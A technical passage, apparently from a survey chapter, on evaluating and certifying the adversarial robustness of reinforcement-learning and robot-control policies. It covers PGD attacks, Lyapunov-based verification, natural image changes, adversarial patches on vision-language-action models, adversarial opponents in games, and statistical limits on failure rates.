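Someone still has to find a suitable V. Yang and colleagues train it together with the controller, and use PGD to search for states that violate the condition. PGD here varies the true state x across the whole box, whereas an attack on a policy varies the observation around one state. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample states on the surface of the box, and use PGD to find the lowest V there. Set ρ to this value times a factor greater than 1.
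2. Sample states throughout the box, and use PGD to increase the violation at each one.
3. Add the resulting states to a dataset.
4. Update the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce the violations in the dataset. Other terms in the loss enlarge S and keep the network weights small, which makes the later proof easier.
5. Repeat these steps, and gradually enlarge the box, until PGD finds no more violations.
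6. Run α,β-CROWN on the finished networks, and search by bisection for the largest ρ it can prove.

Earlier methods found counterexamples during training by running a solver that took a lot of computation. PGD takes much less. If PGD misses a violation, the final proof fails or covers a smaller region, but any guarantee it does give is still correct.

The choice of loss matters here too. Let F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive if V doesn't fall enough, and let H(x) measure how far the next state lies outside the box. Yang and colleagues maximise

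L(x) = ReLU( min( ReLU(F(x)) + c·H(x), ρ − V(x) ) )

where c is a positive weight. As printed, this loss is flat wherever the condition holds, so PGD could only worsen violations that it happened to start from. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use a loss without the ReLUs, which can also guide the search from states where the condition holds.

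The final verification also uses PGD, which α,β-CROWN typically runs first, from a large batch of states. If PGD finds no violation, the verifier computes bounds and runs branch-and-bound over the whole box, and it returns "unknown" if time runs out.

### Training on the bounds

A controller trained only against PGD may meet the condition and still be hard to verify, like the PGD-trained Atari policies, which had certification rates of zero. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the verifier's bounds. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the box into tens of thousands of subregions. For each one, it computes an upper bound on the violation and lowers that bound by gradient descent. After each pass through the data, it halves every subregion whose bound is still positive, along the coordinate that gives the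 lowest loss.

The loss also includes a small PGD term, which removes most violations early so the rest of training can focus on the bounds. Another term keeps S from becoming too small, because a nearly empty region would satisfy the condition trivially.

By the end of training, at least 94% of the subregions were verified for every system, and α,β-CROWN completed the proofs by splitting the remaining subregions further. The next table gives the proof times and, in the last column, the size of the region that Shi and colleagues verified divided by the size of their box.

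| System | Dimensions | Proof time, Yang | Proof time, Shi | Share of box, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 8% |
| PVTOL, a planar take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
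| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The small shares in higher dimensions look worse than they are, because a wide region can still have a tiny volume. Improvements in volume can likewise sound larger than they are. On the lidar quadrotor, the region Shi and colleagues verified has 164 times the volume of the one from Yang and colleagues, but it is less than twice as wide in each direction if both regions have the same shape.

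### When PGD and the proof disagree

On the lidar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. When Shi and colleagues started it from the subregions produced in training, it verified the same networks in 0.8 hours. The controller therefore already met the condition during the first run, and the timeout was not evidence of a violation.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worked in continuous time, where the Lyapunov function V must decrease along each trajectory. They required this only where V is between c₁ and c₂, because the condition fails very close to the goal. The proof then shows that every trajectory starting where V is at most c₂ enters the smaller region where V is at most c₁ and stays there. They checked each controller by simulation, then by PGD, and then by formal proof where possible.

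| System | Dimensions | Simulated trajectories | PGD | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | All converged | No violation | Complete, after 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | All converged | No violation | Trajectories never leave one region, after 58 h |
| PVTOL and ducted fan | 6 | All converged | No violation | Not completed |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | All converged | Often found violations | Not completed |

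For the six-dimensional systems, a tester can't tell whether PGD missed violations or there were none. The proof for the planar quadrotor covers only a thin band of V values, between 0.2 and 0.20001. It shows that no trajectory leaves the region inside the band, but not that every trajectory reaches the goal.

PGD can also miss violations. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that small violations can remain near c₁ and c₂ after training, even though training stops only after PGD has found none for several rounds. During the proof, they use PGD or random sampling to search the subregions with the worst bounds, where they are more likely to find missed violations. They then adjust c₁ or c₂ to exclude any they find. They don't report how often this happened, so their results don't provide an estimate of PGD's miss rate.

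For the 3D quadrotor, longer PGD runs with more restarts often found violations even after prolonged training against PGD. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories all reached the goal. Both can be true because a violation means that V doesn't prove convergence, but the controller may still work. V may rise briefly on a trajectory that still converges, and a different V might prove convergence. If the starting states were independent random samples, the simulations imply with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million trajectories would fail to converge. This bound applies only to the simulated model and to starting states sampled the same way.

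A completed proof can also establish the wrong statement. Yang and colleagues found such an error in earlier work on PVTOL by Wu, Clark and colleagues. The region was supposed to contain the states whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, but the code required even the smallest coordinate to be at least 0.1. This left out every state with any coordinate close to zero, about 47% of the box (1 − 0.9⁶). When the code was corrected, training on this system no longer succeeded.

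### Errors in the observations and the model

Most of these proofs assume that the controller observes the exact state. For the pendulum with only its angle observed and the quadrotor with lidar, a second network estimates the state, and the proofs allow for an initial error in that estimate. But these proofs still assume that the sensor readings are correct, so they don't cover an adversary that changes every observation.

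The α,β-CROWN tutorial gives a condition that could cover one. Let w be a disturbance at each step, and let ψ(w) bound how much it can add to V. The condition becomes

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w)

If ψ(w) never exceeds v, v/κ is at most ρ, and the next state stays in the box as before, no trajectory can leave the region. At the edge, where V = ρ, each step subtracts at least κρ from V and adds at most v.

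The disturbance can be an error in the observation. For the cart, this error adds at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to V per step, so v/κ = 0.2 and the cart ends up within 0.2 of the goal. If it starts at a distance of 1, its distance after t steps is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ. If the reward at each step is 1 minus the distance and the discount factor is 0.99, the return is at least 72.7, compared with 90.8 without an attack. An adversary that shifts the cart's observed position 0.2 toward the goal at every step achieves exactly this lower bound, so it is the worst-case return.

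The same condition can account for errors in the model. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, including the quadrotor's exact mass, and they approximate its continuous motion in steps of 0.01 seconds. If the model's prediction for the cart could be wrong by up to 0.02 per step, the guaranteed final distance would increase by 0.02/κ = 0.2. A system that converges more slowly has a smaller κ, so the same error would increase this distance more.

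Using this condition on a real robot requires a bound on the model's error. Measurements can support that bound, but they cover only finitely many situations. A heavier load or a worn motor could push the error past the bound, and the proof would no longer apply.

A camera makes the modelling problem harder, because the verifier needs a formula that gives the observation for each state. Lidar distances follow from the quadrotor's height and tilt by simple trigonometry, but a camera image also depends on lighting, textures and other objects in view. The size of the image alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the verifier could still split the state instead of the pixels. However, it would have to bound a much larger network and a realistic model of the camera. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

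### Is verification confined to small systems?

In these studies, the methods produced complete proofs only for small systems. The largest has eight dimensions, and its controller has eight units in each hidden layer. By contrast, researchers routinely run PGD on a simulated humanoid with 376 sensor readings. As with images, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the dimension. Shi and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN examined 12 subregions for the strong-motor pendulum, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. They acknowledge that verification may be fundamentally impossible in high enough dimensions.

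Verification time also depends on how the controller was trained. On the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB raised the training time from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours but cut the total time for training and proof from 9 hours to 2.8 hours. Better tools also help. For one two-dimensional system, Li, Zhong and colleagues completed a proof in 4 seconds that took dReal, an older general-purpose solver, almost 11 hours. Many useful controllers also have few state variables. For example, 12 are enough to describe the position, orientation and motion of a rigid drone.

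This reply is convincing for small vehicles and machines with well-understood dynamics, although the failed attempts in twelve dimensions show that even a full drone model is still difficult to verify. It is much weaker for humanoids and for controllers that use cameras. Splitting the state space into boxes will not work in 376 dimensions, and faster hardware would help very little.

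## Failures outside the perturbation set

Neither a PGD result nor a certificate covers observations outside B(s). Both also apply only when the environment behaves as usual, so they do not cover a push, a worn gripper or an opponent with an unfamiliar strategy.

Raising ε often does not help. If a game's image shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edge of a white ball on a black background change from 0 to 1, so ε must be 1 for the set to contain the new frame. The set then contains every possible image, including a blank screen, and a policy that needs to see the ball cannot do well against an adversary that can blank the screen.

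### Lighting, blur and viewpoint

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests Atari policies under six simple changes to the image: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, a change of perspective, and compression artifacts. None of these changes uses information about the policy. For comparison, Korkmaz also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's action. The "impact" of a change is the share of the policy's score above the game's minimum that the change removes. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

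On BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4° had an impact of 0.997 and a shift of one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, compared with 0.982 for the attack. On JamesBond, the brightness and contrast change had an impact of 0.913, compared with 0.451 for the attack. The attack considers one step at a time, so it may have changed many actions in that game without doing much harm. Some of the natural changes were also large. On Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel darker than 115 black if values run from 0 to 255.

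Korkmaz then applied the same changes to policies trained with RADIAL and a version of SA-DQN, two methods that train for robustness within an ε-ball. On BankHeist and Pong, the impact was at least 0.88 in 34 of the 36 combinations of game, change and training method. The settings of these changes had been chosen to defeat ordinary policies, and when every policy fails, the comparison cannot show which is more robust.

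Varying the strength of the changes is more informative. A brightness offset between 3.1 and 20 levels made an adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. A certificate at 1/255 could not have revealed this, because it covers changes of at most one level. PGD with a larger budget might not have shown the difference between the policies either. At 5/255 it defeats SA-DQN on Pong, and it would probably defeat an ordinary policy too, even one that tolerates a simple change in brightness.

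Korkmaz suggests that small adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to the image, so a policy trained to resist them becomes more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. Blur, which removes fine detail, is an exception that fits this explanation. Its impact was 0.983 on the ordinary BankHeist policy and 0.003 on the SA-DQN policy. But its impact was 0.985 on the RADIAL policy, which should also have learned to ignore fine detail. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says these results show that certified adversarial training limits generalization. That seems too broad, given how much such training reduced the impact of blur on the SA-DQN policy.

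Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time. Three studies from autumn 2026 report results for newer models on the same test: *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) for ME-U0, *RoboSeed* (2026) for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) for a model of the same name. The table gives success rates.

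| Model | No change | Lighting | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ (2025 test) | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 94.9% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ME-U0 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| ΔWAM | – | 86.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

The newer models handle a new starting pose much better, but ABot-M0 and ME-U0 still drop about 30 percentage points when the viewpoint changes. *RoboSeed* notes that the categories differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't show that viewpoint changes are harder than lighting changes in general. The figures are also averages over a fixed list of changes, so an adversary who could choose the worst viewpoint on the list would lower performance at least as much.

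Rewording the instruction usually did less harm, but for some models this was because they ignored it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. Insensitivity to an input is only desirable if the policy doesn't need that input, which also applies to the Atari policies that scored well on certification by barely reacting to the screen.

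### Pushes, slips and faulty hardware

A certificate might prove that sensor errors cannot change the policy's action after a push, but that action may still be too weak to keep the robot upright.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, looked for such failures in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a walking policy that had been part of the winning entry in a DARPA competition in underground terrain, and that rarely failed in the field. They trained an attacker, itself a neural network, that could combine three kinds of disturbance:

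- commands to walk at up to 0.5 m/s in any direction or turn at up to 0.5 rad/s
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- forces of up to 15 N on the feet, which imitate stumbling and slipping

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. The attacker, trained with PPO, lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and earned small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. A penalty on the attacker's network weights kept the disturbances smooth. Without it, the disturbances tended to jump between extremes, unlike real errors.

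Shi and colleagues trained an attacker on the policy's own reward with the sign flipped, as in the definition of worst-case return, but it failed to make the robot fall. The walking reward mostly measures how well the robot follows its commands, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly. Even the exact worst-case return could therefore be the wrong measure for a safety claim about falling.

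No single one of the three kinds of disturbance could make the robot fall, but any two together could. On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only false orientation readings and malicious commands, since they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces exactly. The robot began to fall with orientation errors of up to 3°, but not when they scaled the errors down to 2°. Real errors can be that large. The robot's orientation estimate was off by almost 3° at worst on flat indoor ground, and errors grow on slippery or uneven surfaces.

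Ordinary push tests would have missed these weaknesses. On a simpler walking policy, four standard tests with pushes of up to 100 N caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same force limit succeeded every time. The trials show with 95% confidence that random pushes cause a fall at most 0.3% of the time, but they provide little evidence about a well-timed sequence. People did only slightly better than the standard tests. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics knocked the simulated robot over when given five minutes each to try with pushes and false commands.

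Shi and colleagues then continued training the main policy, with a 5% chance of facing the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. Under the resulting policy, new attackers failed to make either the simulated or the real robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The policy followed commands about as accurately as before. This is a large improvement, but the evidence is again only that a search found no failures. Each attacker's training run tends to settle on one method of attack, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

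In a simpler experiment, Shi and colleagues first let an attacker push the robot sideways in one direction only, and trained the policy to resist it. When they allowed pushes in both directions, a new attacker made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing from the side the first attacker could not use.

The robot's own hardware can also change. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered eleven properties of a simulated robot arm, such as its camera position, movement strength and gripper wear, at five levels of severity. The average success rate across eight VLA models fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

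Robustness to one kind of change did not carry over to others. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus succeeded in 78.7% of episodes when the camera moved, compared with 59.0% for the standard version. But when the arm carried out every command in a slightly rotated direction, which leaves the camera image unchanged, the version with extra training succeeded in 66.3% of episodes and the standard version in 67.3%.

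Where an error enters the system also matters. Cui and colleagues added noise to the arm position reported to the policy, and average success stayed at 93.1%. They then added similar noise to the position used by the low-level motor controller. A 2 cm error there cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47%. Attacking only the reported position would have made this model look almost perfectly robust, because the model locates the arm mainly by camera.

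### Printed patches and hostile opponents

An attacker in the street or on a factory floor can rarely edit a robot's sensor readings, but can put something in front of its camera. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees, but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

Printed patches need a different perturbation set. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) limits the patch's area and lets its pixels take any value, whereas an ε-ball allows a small change to every pixel. Neither set contains the other, so a certificate for one doesn't cover the other. Gradient search still works on patches if the attacker has access to the network. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses it to find one patch that steers a VLA model towards a chosen action in many scenes, and also describes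 a version of the attack that needs only the model's outputs.

Such patches can work on real robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 cm square patch in a robot arm's workspace reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The arm ran OpenVLA-7B, an older model and one of the most fragile in the tests by Fei and colleagues, so newer models may resist such patches better.

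An opponent can make a policy fail without falsifying any of its observations. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied games between two simulated humanoids that observe each other's joint positions. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner had learned by playing against copies of its opponent, and it lost 47% of games to a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it, for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. This blocker won 86% of games. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

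To test whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, its view of the blocker was replaced with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the same blocker. Every observation that made the original runner fall was accurate, so the distance between the true and observed states was zero. A certificate for any ε could hold at every step of such a game, and the runner would still lose.

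Further training against this blocker cut its win rate to around 10%. Gleave describes training the runner for 20 million steps, with half of the episodes against the hostile blocker and half against a normal one. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first. The new blocker lay down and tripped the runner, which suggests that the training had only made the runner harder to confuse.

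Later work found the same pattern in Go programs that play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a strategy that beats KataGo even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

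Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** The original attacker never beat the defended program. After further training, it won 92% of games, at 8% of the computing cost of the defence.
- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The final program usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round did better against deep search and won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.
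- **A different network architecture.** The new program lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the original attacker.

In the alternating scheme, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them once they were known. A policy's success against earlier attackers is therefore weak evidence that it would resist attackers trained against it.

The walking robot fared better, since new attackers failed against its improved policy. This may be because Shi and colleagues kept the disturbances within narrow ranges, whereas a Go opponent can play any legal move. Or they may have searched less thoroughly for attacks. Their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

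### Choosing a perturbation set

If a perturbation set leaves out errors that the sensors produce, the harm an attack finds is still realistic, but a certificate doesn't cover the omitted errors. If the set includes errors that never occur, a certificate still covers every error that does, but an attack may find failures that will never happen in practice.

Measured errors are the best starting point for setting perturbation limits. Shi and colleagues set theirs by comparing the robot's orientation estimates with motion-capture data and drawing on field experience. They did not perturb the joint angles because modern joint sensors are almost exact. A single ε for every coordinate would have allowed the same error in the joint angles as in the orientation estimates.

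Measurements can't set a hard limit on sensor error. If a tester records 1,000 independent errors and uses the largest as the perturbation budget, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of future errors will exceed it. That still allows about three in an episode of 1,000 steps. Successive readings are usually correlated, so 1,000 readings from one run provide only as much information as a much smaller independent sample.

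Many realistic changes to an image depend on only a few numbers. A change in lighting, for example, might turn each pixel sᵢ into

ŝᵢ = c · sᵢ + b

where c sets the contrast and b the brightness. For a given frame, this is linear in c and b, so a verifier can treat it as an extra first layer of the network. Branch-and-bound then has to split two numbers instead of thousands of pixels, which makes a certificate for lighting changes of this form much more practical. PGD can search the same set by following the gradient with respect to c and b. A new camera position is harder, because it reveals parts of the scene that the original frame doesn't contain.

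Enlarging the perturbation set to cover more failures can make the task impossible for any policy. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open country can recover from large errors, but the same errors on the bridge may make crossing impossible. In the paper's grid-world experiment, a standard method that plans for the worst case avoided the goal. The paper proposes weakening the attack wherever it would remove too much of the achievable return. This is sensible for training, but a safety claim can't use the same rule, because real sensor faults don't get smaller in places where errors are harder to recover from.

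Reporting results at several budgets avoids having to pick one. LIBERO-RIG has five severity levels, so an operator can look up the one that matches their equipment. The finding that the walking robot fell at 3° but not at 2° is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result.

Defenders of the ε-ball can reply that a narrow, exact claim is better than a broad, vague one. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a robot, so nobody can prove that it is robust to "real-world conditions". Some errors match the ε-ball exactly. A sensor that rounds to the nearest 0.01 is off by at most 0.005 in each coordinate, and a certificate for that bound covers every rounding error. A failure inside a small set also disproves robustness over any larger set that contains the small one.

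This is a good reason to keep testing and certifying against small perturbations, but a weaker one to train for them alone, because the brightness results suggest that such training can make a policy more fragile to other changes. A developer can check for this by running the same lighting, camera and push tests before and after the training.

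## What a PGD result can support in a robustness claim

PGD is not a certificate, but developers still have good reasons to run it. If they describe the result accurately, it is useful evidence.

### The case for PGD

PGD takes little enough compute that a developer can run it on every new version of a policy. If the developer fixes the settings and random seeds, another team can repeat the test.

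In a deterministic simulator, a tester can also save the perturbed observations from a failure and replay them to reproduce it. But a changed action is not always a failure. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a PGD attack, or a larger budget for it, sometimes raised the reward. They point out that PGD only tries to change the action, and the original action may not have been the best one. Mohan and colleagues tested a LunarLander policy that scored 1.428 under PGD, where 1 means no change in return. They explain that small perturbations helped this policy because it was weak, and warn against reading the score as robustness. A tester should therefore count bad outcomes instead of changed actions.

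PGD also runs on networks that are too large to verify. Complete closed-loop proofs have so far covered systems with up to eight dimensions, while gradient attacks already work on models that control robot arms from camera images. This is a strong reason to use PGD to look for failures. But a PGD search that finds no failures isn't better evidence of robustness just because a proof is infeasible.

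### Comparing policies under the same attack

PGD-style attacks can show how a policy's return under attack changes during training. Zhang and colleagues tested five checkpoints of a Hopper policy with Robust Sarsa, which uses gradients to lower a critic's estimate of the return. The return under attack rose from 716 early in training to 3,181 at the 80% mark, then fell to 2,244 by the end. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, with a standard error of about 90 for the last two, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It would give a developer good reason to keep the earlier checkpoint and investigate.

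However, the drop doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint has the better worst case. Both returns are upper bounds on the worst-case return, and a stronger attack might reduce the earlier checkpoint's return below the later one's.

Published results include such reversals. Li and colleagues compared ordinary policies with "robust" ones trained for the worst case. The table shows the returns under two gradient attacks and the lowest return under any of six attacks.

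| Policy | No attack | Critic attack | MAD | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,081 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 79 |
| Hopper, robust | 2,101 | 3,156 | 2,225 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,662 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 336 |
| Walker2d, robust | 2,095 | 2,360 | 1,944 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 5,048 | 3,281 | 918 | −213 |
| HalfCheetah, robust | 1,412 | 1,359 | 1,402 | 1,079 |
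| Ant, ordinary | 5,381 | 4,696 | 1,768 | −3,107 |
| Ant, robust | 1,709 | 1,976 | 1,839 | 1,648 |

The robust policy has the higher minimum on all four tasks. But a tester who used only the critic attack would have preferred the ordinary policy on three, and a tester who used only MAD would have preferred the ordinary policy on Walker2d.

The ordinary policies scored higher under attack in these cases because they had higher returns to begin with, and the attacks did too little damage to close the gap. On Walker2d, MAD lowered the ordinary policy's return by only 3%, so the comparison was almost the same with and without the attack. When returns barely fall and the ranking stays the same, the tester should suspect that the attack is too weak before concluding that both policies are robust.

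Atari scores can mislead in the same way. On RoadRunner with a budget of 3/255, a RADIAL policy scored over 10,000 under earlier attacks, but Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to reduce its score to somewhere above 1,000.

PGD comparisons between two versions of a policy are most trustworthy when both have the same architecture and training method, and least trustworthy when one version's training has changed the gradients that the attack uses.

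### A ladder of claims

The next table lists six claims a developer might make, the evidence each one needs, and sample wording for each. The samples use invented numbers and describe an imaginary lander that chooses which thruster to fire based on its altitude reading.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | One attack that causes the failure, with a replay | "Altitude errors of up to 0.2 m caused a crash in 31 of 50 landings." |
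| Survived this attack | Test episodes under one fully described attack | "No crash occurred in 50 landings under 10-step PGD with errors of up to 0.2 m." |
| Survived a suite of attacks fitted to this policy | Several kinds of attack, including learned adversaries, each tuned against this policy | "The most harmful of eight attacks, including 500 adversaries trained against this policy, caused 2 crashes in 1,000 new landings." |
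| Holds with stated confidence under smoothing | A smoothing certificate for the policy as deployed, with its noise | "With noise of σ = 0.1 m on every reading, at least 90% of landings succeed against any adversary with a total ℓ2 budget of 0.1 m per episode (95% confidence)." |
| Proved for these states | A sound bound on the network's output at each listed state | "At 10,000 recorded states, no error of up to 0.2 m changes which thruster fires." |
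| Proved for the closed loop | A proof that covers the policy, the dynamics and the observation errors | "In the stated model, every landing from region S ends on the pad, whatever the errors of up to 0.2 m at each step." |

PGD alone can support only the first two claims. It can contribute to the claim about a suite of attacks, and it can quickly refute any claim that no failure exists.

The later claims don't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a proof for 10,000 recorded states doesn't cover a state outside that set. A smoothing certificate covers whole episodes, but usually for a much smaller perturbation budget.

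Papers often claim more than their evidence supports. In *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) trained Atari policies with one penalty that widened the gap between the chosen action and the others, and another that shrank the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. Their BankHeist policy scored 1,617 without an attack, 1,621 under 10-step PGD and 1,620 under 50-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. FGSM and a saliency attack gave similar results, and they concluded that the method significantly improves robustness.

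All three attacks follow gradients, which the training deliberately made small. Qu and colleagues list the attacker's difficulty in computing perturbations as a benefit of small gradients. They argue that the wider gap between actions reduces gradient masking, but a transfer attack or a gradient-free search would have tested this directly. Their theorem that training improves robustness also ignores the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion, so it assumes that the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget. The policies may well be robust, but these results show only that they survived three gradient attacks.

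Proofs can contain mistakes too. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in the bound on lost return that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. The correction is small and the bound was already very loose, but a guarantee based on the old constant could have been slightly too high.

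### How much do fifty episodes show?

Suppose that an attack makes a policy fail with probability p in each episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper limit on p, set this equal to 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. After fifty episodes without a failure, the limit is about 5.8%.

| Episodes | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
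|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |

The limit applies only to the tested policy, under that attack, from that distribution of starting states. A policy could survive PGD in all fifty episodes and still fail in all fifty under a learned adversary. Running more PGD episodes would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under PGD, but no information about the stronger attack.

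Small samples also make comparisons between policies unreliable. Suppose one policy fails in 3 of 50 episodes and another fails in none of 50. If both had the same underlying failure rate, three failures across the 100 episodes would all fall on the first policy about 12% of the time. Testing both policies from the same starting states and with the same random events can reduce this noise.

### Searching for rare failures

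For some systems, even a failure rate of 0.03% is far too high, and random testing takes a very long time to find failures that rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied policies that kept a simulated humanoid standing or drove a simulated car. They left the observations unaltered and searched for ordinary starting conditions, such as a standing posture or the shape of a track, from which the humanoid would fall or the car would hit a wall.

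The median humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 random episodes, more than the policy was trained on.

To speed up the search, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from each start. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions during training. The search then repeats two steps until the policy fails:

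1. Draw many random starts and predict the risk of each.
2. Run the policy from the start with the highest predicted risk.

For the humanoid policies, this method found a fall after 33 episodes in the median case. For the driving policies, it found a failure after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 episodes in the median humanoid case and found no falls for one humanoid policy.

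#### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search that favours dangerous starts produces more failures than normal operation would, so the tester has to correct for this. Importance sampling does so by weighting each failure by the start's normal probability divided by its probability in the test.

For example, suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, and the policy fails from half of the hard starts and never from the easy ones. The true failure rate is 0.05%. If the tester chooses hard starts half the time, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 episodes, the tester would expect 25 failures and an estimate of 25 × 0.002/100 = 0.05%, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need 2,000 episodes on average to produce one failure.

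Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For driving, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000.

The method also helped them choose between policies. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid policy they compared, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

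The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor rates a dangerous kind of start as safe, a short test will probably skip it and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

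This search varies the start and PGD varies the observations, so a tester could combine them by running PGD within each episode and searching for starts from which the attack succeeds. The weighted estimate would then be of the failure rate under that PGD attack.

Later work uses the same idea. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes failure-prone starts with ordinary ones, which limits how large the weights can get. If one test in ten uses an ordinary start, no weight can exceed 10. Limiting the weights makes it possible to prove a high-confidence upper limit on the failure rate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling for a policy on Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy fails about once in 2,800 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to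 see 100 failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, for events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge an attack result only if they know what the attacker was allowed to do and how hard it tried. A report should include:

- the threat model: the norm, the budget in physical units, which readings the attacker can change, and whether the budget applies per step or per episode
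- the loss, the number and size of the steps, the starting point and the number of restarts
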